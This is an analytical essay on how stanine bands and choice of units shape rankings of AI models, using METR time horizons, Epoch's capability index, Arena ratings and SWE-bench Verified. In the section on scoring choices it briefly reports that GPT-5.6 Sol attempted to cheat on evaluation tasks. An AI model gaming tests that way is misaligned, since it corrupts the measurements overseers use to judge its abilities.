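Awards and wins exaggerate differences in another way. A golfer who needs slightly fewer strokes than the rest may win many more tournaments, because only first place counts as a win. For the same players, strokes per round could look nearly normally distributed while tournament wins have a long tail. Both measures are valid, though a coach might learn more from strokes and a sponsor may care mainly about wins.

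If a supervisor rates workers from 1 to 5, nobody can score above 5, so the ratings cannot have a heavy upper tail even if one worker produces ten times as much as the others. Ratings that look normally distributed are therefore poor evidence that output is normally distributed. Stanines have the same kind of ceiling, at 9.

Later researchers stopped simply choosing between normal and Pareto distributions. In *Cumulative Advantage*, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) examined 229 data sets, which also covered sales and manufacturing jobs. A power law was more likely in complex jobs and those with more autonomy, and less likely where something limited how much a person could produce. An assembly-line worker, for example, can't work much faster than the line moves, but nothing similar limits how many copies of a book an author can sell.

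In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared several possible shapes for 229 samples. An exponential tail, which falls faster than a Pareto tail but more slowly than a normal one, best described about 75% of them. This was a substantial change of position for Aguinis, one of the two original advocates of the power law, though most of the samples were still far from normal.

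These shapes imply very different spreads within the top band. In a pure exponential distribution that starts at zero, the 96th percentile is 3.2 times the mean and the 99.9th is 6.9 times the mean, so a worker at the 99.9th percentile produces 2.1 times as much as one who barely earns a 9. In the Pareto population with a = 1.5, the ratio was 11.7. For a one-in-a-million worker, the ratio is 4.3 in the exponential distribution and 1,170 in the Pareto.

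## METR's time horizons for 24 AI models

Like counts of papers or sales, a time horizon has no top score, although METR eventually runs out of tasks long enough to test it. By June 2026 METR had published horizons for 24 models on Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite it introduced that January. They range from about 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

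### From timed experts to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as pass or fail.

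To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The professionals are new to each project, and METR thinks an employee who already knew the work would usually be faster.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in METR's suite have no usable human timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for them. Long tasks are the worst affected, with human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These long tasks matter most for the newest models.

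METR then runs the AI system several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance p of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and p is one half. The curve depends only on the ratio of t to h, so lengthening a task from 1 hour to 2 has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from 8 hours to 16.

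Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its fitted curve predicts 80% success at about 70 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6, which gives predicted success rates of 81% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve falls so slowly, small changes in the results can change the horizon substantially.

Even failures on easy tasks can change a model's time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

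The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 also made the curves too shallow. The fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

### Three sets of stanines for the same models

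The table bands METR's published estimates in three ways, with all 24 models as the reference group. The rank stanines round the fixed shares to whole models, giving bands of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 models. The other two columns are linear stanines, one calculated from minutes and one from the logarithm of minutes. Mythos counts as exactly 960 minutes.

| Model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Rank | Linear, minutes | Linear, log minutes |
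|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 960 or more | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 719 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 2026 | 678 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 394 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | 390 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 350 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 342 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
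| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 237 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 237 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 101 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 38 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
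| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (November) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5's figure of 214 minutes replaces an estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes from METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks. The figures for Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol date from after the March correction, but most of the others are older. For example, GPT-5.2 has 6.6 hours in the table and about 5.9 hours in Metavert's later list. Cutting the six newest uncorrected figures by the full 20% would move a few models by one band each, but it would not change which models get a 9 in any column.

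Only Mythos gets a 9 by rank. GPT-4 Turbo gets a 1 and Claude 3 Opus gets a 3, although their horizons differ by about a minute. That difference is almost certainly too small to measure, since in January METR gave the two GPT-4 versions in the table 95% intervals from 1.6 to about 7 minutes. The scores differ because ranking puts a fixed share of the models in each of the lower bands, however similar they are.

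The mean horizon is 222.2 minutes and the standard deviation is 255.1, so the top band starts at 222.2 + 1.75 × 255.1 = 668.6 minutes. Three of the 24 models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sol) are above it, which is about 12%, or three times the share in a normal population. Bands 7 and 8 are empty because no model has a horizon between 394 and 678 minutes. Bands 1 and 2 are empty because a model would need a negative horizon to fall in them. The eight models with horizons of 20 minutes or less are all in band 3, although the longest is nearly seven times the shortest.

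On log minutes, no model gets a 9, because the top band starts at about 32 hours, longer than any model's horizon. The spacing of the models explains this. If developers release models regularly and horizons grow at a steady percentage rate, the logarithms will be spaced about evenly. In a uniform distribution, the highest value is √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the mean, and a 9 requires 1.75. So in a group that improves steadily for years, the newest model could be far ahead of the oldest and still get an 8.

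None of the columns can show whether the distribution has a heavy tail. In minutes, the mean is twice the median of 111, so the values are clearly skewed. But 24 values are too few to distinguish a heavy tail from steady growth, and a few developers made all of these models, often as successive versions of one product.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines what would happen if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error multiplied every horizon by the same number, the stanines in all three sets would stay the same.

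### How one uncertain value moves the others

The highest horizon, Mythos's, is also the least certain. METR describes it only as likely at least 16 hours, so 960 minutes is a likely minimum. To show the effect of an error in this one value, the next table recalculates the linear stanines in minutes with two higher values for Mythos, 1,045 minutes (about 17.4 hours) and 3,300 minutes (55 hours, the upper end of METR's confidence interval).

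| Linear stanine in minutes | Mythos at 960 | Mythos at 1,045 | Mythos at 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Adding about 40 minutes to Mythos's horizon is enough to push Sol out of the top band. If Mythos's horizon is 55 hours, the mean rises to 320 minutes and the standard deviation to 654 minutes. Opus 4.6 then falls from band 9 to band 6, and all thirteen models from GPT-4 Turbo up to o3 are in band 4. GPT-4 moves up a band because Mythos, released three years later, performed beyond the range METR could measure.

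The rank stanines stay the same because Mythos was already in first place. The log stanines change only slightly, with Mythos rising to 9 and Opus 4.5 and o3 each dropping one band.

However, scoring choices can also change stanines based on rank. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol treats attempts to cheat as failures. When METR discarded those attempts instead, it got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because several informative long tasks had no data left. If Sol were at 71 hours and Mythos still at 16, Sol would get the only 9 by rank and Mythos would drop to 8. With stanines computed from minutes, Mythos and Opus 4.6 would both drop from 9 to 6. METR does not regard any of its figures for Sol as a robust measurement.

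Opus 4.6 has similar problems. With the 9-hour horizon that METR got from the altered easy-task results, its linear stanine in minutes would be 8. METR also recalculated the horizon using only its private tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the stanine 7 if the other models' figures stayed the same. Most of the drop came from leaving out a handful of public machine-learning projects on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those projects, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6's stanine by rank would stay at 8 with either figure.

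The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be overestimates, because an overestimate can put a task among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

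*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and writes that the suite can hardly distinguish between models at this level. The table puts Opus 4.6 only 41 minutes ahead of Sol, whose interval is also very wide. This evidence supports giving the two models the same stanine, as all three columns do.

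The intervals probably make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and an unusually easy or hard set would tend to shift all the models' horizons together. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 is more than a hundredfold and is not in doubt, but the linear stanines in minutes place the two models at 6 and 3.

### Norms fixed in 2024 and norms that move

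So far every model has belonged to the reference group. A tester who wanted to track progress might instead fix the norms at some date and give later models stanines on the old scale. If the norms came from the nine models released by the end of 2024, the mean time horizon would be 12.0 minutes and the standard deviation 11.1 minutes, so the top band would start at about 31 minutes.

Of the nine models, only OpenAI's o1, at 38 minutes, gets a stanine of 9. All fifteen later models also get a 9, so 16 of the 24 share the top band, with horizons from 38 minutes to more than 16 hours. The longest is at least 25 times the shortest. Using logarithms moves the boundary only to about 37.6 minutes, and the same 16 models are above it.

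Removing the cap works better here than it did when the leaders were in the reference group. On the log scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 10 and Mythos 16, and a later model with a longer horizon would not change either score. If the scores were calculated from minutes instead, Mythos would score 175, which is too high to make sense on a nine-point scale.

Eight of the nine models in the 2024 norm group have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI systems. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The spacing between the models that set the norms may therefore be unreliable, but later models are so far ahead that most would still get a 9.

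Fixed norms quickly go out of date when models improve this fast. In January METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. On the 2024 log scale, the floor of the top band is about 2.2 doublings above the mean, which leading models would cover in under ten months at that rate.

The alternative is to keep updating the reference group, for example by using only models released in the previous twelve months. In August 2025 that group would have held eight models with a mean of 84 minutes, and GPT-5, at 214 minutes, would have got a 9 on the linear scale. By the end of June 2026 the group would have held twelve models with a mean of 412 minutes, and GPT-5, still at 214 minutes, would have got a 3.

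Moving norms keep the scale useful for comparing the newest models. In June 2026, Mythos would have the only 9, Opus 4.6 an 8 and Sol a 7. But scores from different years aren't comparable. GPT-5 in 2025 and Mythos in 2026 would both get a 9, although Mythos's horizon is at least four times as long. That might not matter to a buyer choosing among current models. However, a series of moving stanines wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, because the leading model would score near the top every year whether progress was fast or slow.

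A tester could publish both numbers or date each set of norms. Either way, readers would need the horizons to know how much had changed.

### Missing models and newer measurements

The reference group of 24 is not a representative sample of AI models. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff time and prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. It has not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR introduced the current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some because they were far behind the leading models when they were released.

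A 5 in the table therefore means average among models that were mostly near the frontier at release. If METR had also tested ten weaker models with 30-minute horizons, GPT-5's rank stanine would rise from 5 to 6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 4 to 5.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the leading models' horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

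A 40-hour working week (2,400 minutes) is above the 32 hours where the top log band of the 24-model group starts, so norms fixed in June would have put GPT-6 Astra in the top band on all three scales by November. If GPT-6 Astra joined the reference group at 2,400 minutes, Mythos's linear stanine in minutes would fall from 9 to 8 and Opus 4.6's from 9 to 7. These comparisons are rough because METR changed the tasks between the two sets of results.

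For some recent models, METR no longer relies mainly on time horizons. In observations from September 23, published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Such a finding ranks the two models without measuring the distance between them. With enough of these comparisons, a tester could work out rank stanines, but not linear ones.

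## Capability indexes and Elo ratings: does the unit create the tail?

METR's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1 shows which ranks higher but not by how much. Two widely used measures show both. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number, and Arena's ratings summarise which of two AI answers people prefer. Neither has a maximum, so a heavy upper tail is possible in both. But both depend on a choice of unit, as did the time horizons, which looked skewed in minutes and evenly spread in logarithms.

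### From benchmark scores to one number

A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks so that it can compare models released years apart. Its index is a latent-trait score, an ability estimate that a statistical model infers from results on benchmarks of differing difficulty. The formula is

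score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two models that score 88% and 27% on a benchmark. If the benchmark's steepness, α, is 1, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88, and the second is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. That puts them 3 units apart. On a steeper benchmark with α = 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

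Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all its scores, which cover roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common are still comparable if other models have scores on both sets.

The formula leaves the zero and the size of the unit open. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D and halving every α. Epoch AI fixes both the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, according to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Such rescaling changes neither rank nor linear stanines, since the mean and standard deviation change along with the scores.

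### Sixty models in nine bands

The next table sorts 60 models into bands, using index values that Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026. All but one of the models came out after the start of 2025. The mean is 148.7 and the standard deviation is 6.1, so the top linear band starts at 148.7 + 1.75 × 6.1 = 159.4.

| Stanine | Expected in a normal group of 60 | Models by rank | Models by linear stanine |
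|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |

Only two models get a 9 by both methods, GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) and Claude Fable 5 (161.0). Of the 60 models, 49 get the same stanine from both, and the other eleven differ by one band. When the scores were time horizons in minutes, only nine of 24 models got the same stanine from both.

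There is no sign of a heavy upper tail. GPT-5.5 Pro is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 60 values from a normal population would on average be about 2.3 above it. The outlier is the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 129.3, or 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. Its low position mostly reflects which models are in the group. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that the index ranked 198 models, so the full list would have about eight models in the top 4% and include many more old, weak ones.

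The values are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, almost four bands wide. Refitting the index can change the order of the models. Epoch AI's table from around May had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.3. In the summer table, Gemini was at 155.1, behind Opus 4.6 at 155.6.

### The same progress on two axes

Plotted against release date, the index rises in a fairly straight line, while time horizons in minutes curve steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

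The algebra supports the first half of that claim. METR's formula for the chance of success, 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β), is the same as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

METR uses the logarithm of the horizon h in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length t in place of difficulty. It measures task length by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores. METR also fits a slope for each AI model, whereas Epoch AI fits one for each benchmark.

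METR tests each model on its whole suite, so the number of tasks a model passes contains nearly all the information the fitted curve uses. Lewis finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with this raw score, and that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points. A steady rise in the share of tasks passed therefore appears as exponential growth when the horizon is measured in minutes.

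Lewis also reports a correlation of about 0.97 between index values and their rank order. A normal population would give 0.98 and the lognormal with s = 1 about 0.69, so the figure is further evidence against a heavy tail in index points. Lewis doesn't think it discredits the index, since any fairly even spread of values would produce a similar correlation.

Changing the unit moves the 60 models' tail from the bottom of the group to the top, although the models, their order and the test results stay the same. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rough rule, a model's implied horizon relative to GPT-5's is 2^((index − 150) / 5), which gives GPT-5.5 Pro 4.8 times GPT-5's horizon. Linear stanines computed from these implied horizons put five models in band 9, none in band 8, twenty in band 4 and none in bands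 1 or 2. GPT-5.5 Pro is now 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one case in 6,000 would be further above it in a normal population. GPT-4o is no longer an outlier.

Treating minutes as units of capability leads to some odd conclusions. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, a horizon of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, which would make Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Few people would describe it that way. METR's older estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives the same result.

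Lewis concedes that this example is partly unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. Measured by the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier growth. But any exponential curve produces steps larger than all the growth before them. If horizons double every six months, the growth of the last seven months always exceeds all earlier growth. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, whose horizons METR could measure better, was also larger than all the growth up to Opus 4.1.

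Lewis suspects that the exponential comes more from people than from AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty for them, and psychologists usually find that completion times are roughly lognormal. A mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a specialist solves in an hour, but most people would hesitate to call the specialist a hundred times as able. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by ability, and the heavy tail in minutes comes from the spread of human working times.

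### Are index points equal steps?

Linear stanines need an interval scale, and Epoch AI describes its index as one. It writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not be linear in index points.

Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the assumed curve. The logistic function makes the move from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the move from 50% to 88% worth two, and another S-shaped curve would space the models differently. The data give little basis for choosing between such curves. When the index's designers replaced the logistic curve with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, the two versions explained about 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

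This matters little by itself, because the broad trend survives a change of curve. The bigger problem is that every benchmark must have a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share one shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the results would determine only the order of the models.

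An early version of the index put the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The designers suggested that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that sparse data on older models had distorted the index. Either could be right, so the mismatch doesn't refute the claim of equal steps, but it shows how hard the claim is to test.

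The same doubt affects claims about speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and notes a similar acceleration of 40% in METR's horizons that October. Lewis thinks the two findings may share a flaw. Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Either change could make steady progress look as if it had sped up. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since models may have improved faster when the tests changed.

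One option is to use units that people already care about. Vaintrob argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have "squishy" units, because whoever picks the tasks decides how much each kind of progress counts. She has more confidence in natural quantities such as time horizons, the profits AI agents earn, or how much faster people work with AI help. A heavy tail in such a unit can matter a great deal in practice. For example, someone who pays for work by the hour may have good reason to treat a ten-hour task as worth ten one-hour tasks, whatever the difference in the ability they require.

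Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what a buyer will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them. But natural units can give conflicting results. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20% slowdown with AI to, with many caveats, a 20% speed-up. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, yet any effect on employment is hard to see. One reader replied to Lewis that if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

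Other replies questioned how much is in dispute. One reader thought the index and the time horizon were plainly the same thing in different units, so linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Another wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. A third pointed out that even temperature needed a choice of scale, and recommended asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to finish a particular week-long task. Lewis also accepts that people can judge some distances roughly, and that capability is closer to linear in index points than in, say, the 250th power of the index. Such rough judgments can rule out absurd scales, but they can't determine exactly where a boundary half a standard deviation away should fall.

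### Elo ratings and winning odds

Competitive games offer a clearer unit, the odds of winning. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A is three times as strong as B, A wins three games out of four. A strength of zero means always losing, so strengths have a true zero and can support ratios. An Elo rating, the kind chess players use, is a logarithm of this strength, R = 400 × log₁₀ s plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the same chance is

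P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. (In games with draws, the formula gives the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw.)

Arena applies this to AI on a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It began with Elo ratings and moved to the Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. It still scales its scores to the familiar chess range, a change Arena calls purely cosmetic.

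On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models for text. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. The top 4% is 17 models, so the top fifteen all get a rank stanine of 9. The top band hides very little here, because a 34-point gap means voters would prefer the leader to the fifteenth model only about 55% of the time.

Changing the unit makes only a small difference over such a range. Arena also lists ten models with the best rating for their cost, from Granite 4.1 8B at 1,305 up to Gemini 4 Carbon, which is 222 points higher and 3.6 times as strong. With these ten as the reference group, switching from ratings to strengths changes three linear stanines by one band each, including Gemini 4 Carbon's, which rises from 7 to 8.

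A wider range of ratings gives a very different result. The next table uses five imaginary players spaced 400 points apart.

| Rating | Strength | Linear stanine from ratings | Linear stanine from strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 10,000 | 8 | 9 |
| 2,200 | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,400 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The ratings are evenly spaced and the strengths have one extreme value, but both columns give the same predicted result for every game. If ratings are normally distributed, strengths are lognormal. A standard deviation of 174 rating points gives the lognormal with s = 1, in which more than half the population gets a linear stanine of 4.

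Both units can be used to predict wins, but neither necessarily measures skill outside the contest. Lewis notes that the better player wins more reliably in tennis than in football, so equal differences in skill could produce unequal differences in rating. Similarly, if Arena voters mostly asked easy questions, two models might win about equally often even though one was far better at hard questions.

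### What ranks avoid, and what they depend on

Rank stanines avoid the argument over units because they depend only on the order of the scores. Linear stanines generally stay the same only when the new unit turns every score x into mx + c, with m above zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

But ranks depend on how many models companies choose to release. Lewis imagines that every company except Anthropic gives up, while Anthropic has one much stronger model that it hasn't released. If Anthropic releases it on 1 January 2027, the top of the ranking rises by one place. If Anthropic releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the top rises by a hundred places over the same period, so progress measured in ranks looks unprecedented.

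Stanines turn places into percentages, but they can still move in the same way. Suppose Anthropic added five minor versions of Fable 5 to the 60-model group, each with an index value of 162. GPT-5.5 Pro would fall from first to sixth out of 65, and its rank stanine would drop from 9 to 8, even though its value would still be 161.3. Its linear stanine would also drop to 8, because the new models would raise the lower limit of the top band to 161.7. A fixed reference group would prevent both changes.

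Extra versions are common in real rankings. Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 twice each, with and without a high-effort setting, so these two models hold four of the top fifteen places. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new entries on at least one leaderboard on five of the six days from 13 to 18 October 2026.

The pace of releases also affects how long a model keeps the lead. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. In November 2026 the first version of GPT-4 ranked 307th of 427 on Arena, which gives it a rank stanine of 4. Many of the 306 entries above it are versions of the same few models, so its stanine would be higher if Arena counted each of those models once.

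## The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard: when differences at the top are noise

On Arena, the top band hid little because the leaders were close together. Leaders can also bunch up on a test with a maximum score, and some of the differences between them may be luck.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets a description of each problem and the project's code, and it solves the problem if its changes pass tests it can't see.

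*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the leaderboard as it stood on 27 February 2026. Each of the 173 entries combined a model with an agent, the software that lets the model read files and run code. Two entries tied for first place with 396 problems solved (79.2%), and the third solved 394. Three of the top seven used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different agents and settings, and their scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A stanine here would therefore describe the combination of model and agent, not the model alone.

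### Why the winner's score is too high

The 500 problems are a sample of the similar problems the benchmark could have used. Another 500 would have given every system a slightly different score. For a system at 79.2%, the typical difference from its long-run score is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or about 1.8 points.

When many systems have similar scores, the one in first place is probably both good and lucky in its sample of problems, so its score overstates its ability on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the company that wins an auction for an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there.

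To illustrate the effect of noise, Xu and colleagues simulated two systems that solve 50% and 50.5% of problems in the long run. Over many tests of 500 problems, the winning score averaged 51.5%, and the worse system won 43% of the time.

To estimate the effect on a real leaderboard, they use a form of bootstrap, a method that treats the available data as a stand-in for everything the data could have been:

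1. Draw 268 of the 500 problems at random, allowing the same problem to come up more than once. Keep every system's result on each problem drawn, since systems often fail on the same ones.
2. Rank all 173 systems by their scores on the draw.
3. Take the winner's score on the draw and subtract its score on the full 500. The difference estimates how much the draw favoured it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
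5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck matters less with 500 problems than with 268.

The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. Draws of the full 500 would tend to make small gaps on the real leaderboard look genuine, whereas smaller draws are noisy enough to hide them.

The correction is 1.12 points for first place and smaller for second. Because the two leaders are tied, Xu and colleagues give both the average, 0.90 points, which lowers both scores to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.90-point correction.

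### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction by splitting the problems into two random halves, choosing a winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. Averaged over 200 such splits of SWE-bench Verified, the winner scored 1.96 points lower on the second half. After the correction, the average error was 0.18 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the average size of the error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

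The correction worked less well for lower places. The second-place system's score on SWE-bench Verified was 0.66 points too high before the correction and 0.72 points too low after it.

The second test used 100 simulated leaderboards with known true abilities. The correction reduced the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction doesn't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

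### Thirteen systems in the leading tier

The same 5,000 draws show how secure each system's rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third system in 26.4%, with ties for first divided among the tied systems. Xu and colleagues then dropped the lowest and highest 10% of each system's ranks, and the last column gives the interval that remains.

| System | Score | Problems solved | 80% interval for its place |
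|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE + Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 396 | 1 to 6 |
| Sonar + Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 396 | 1 to 6 |
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 394 | 1 to 7 |
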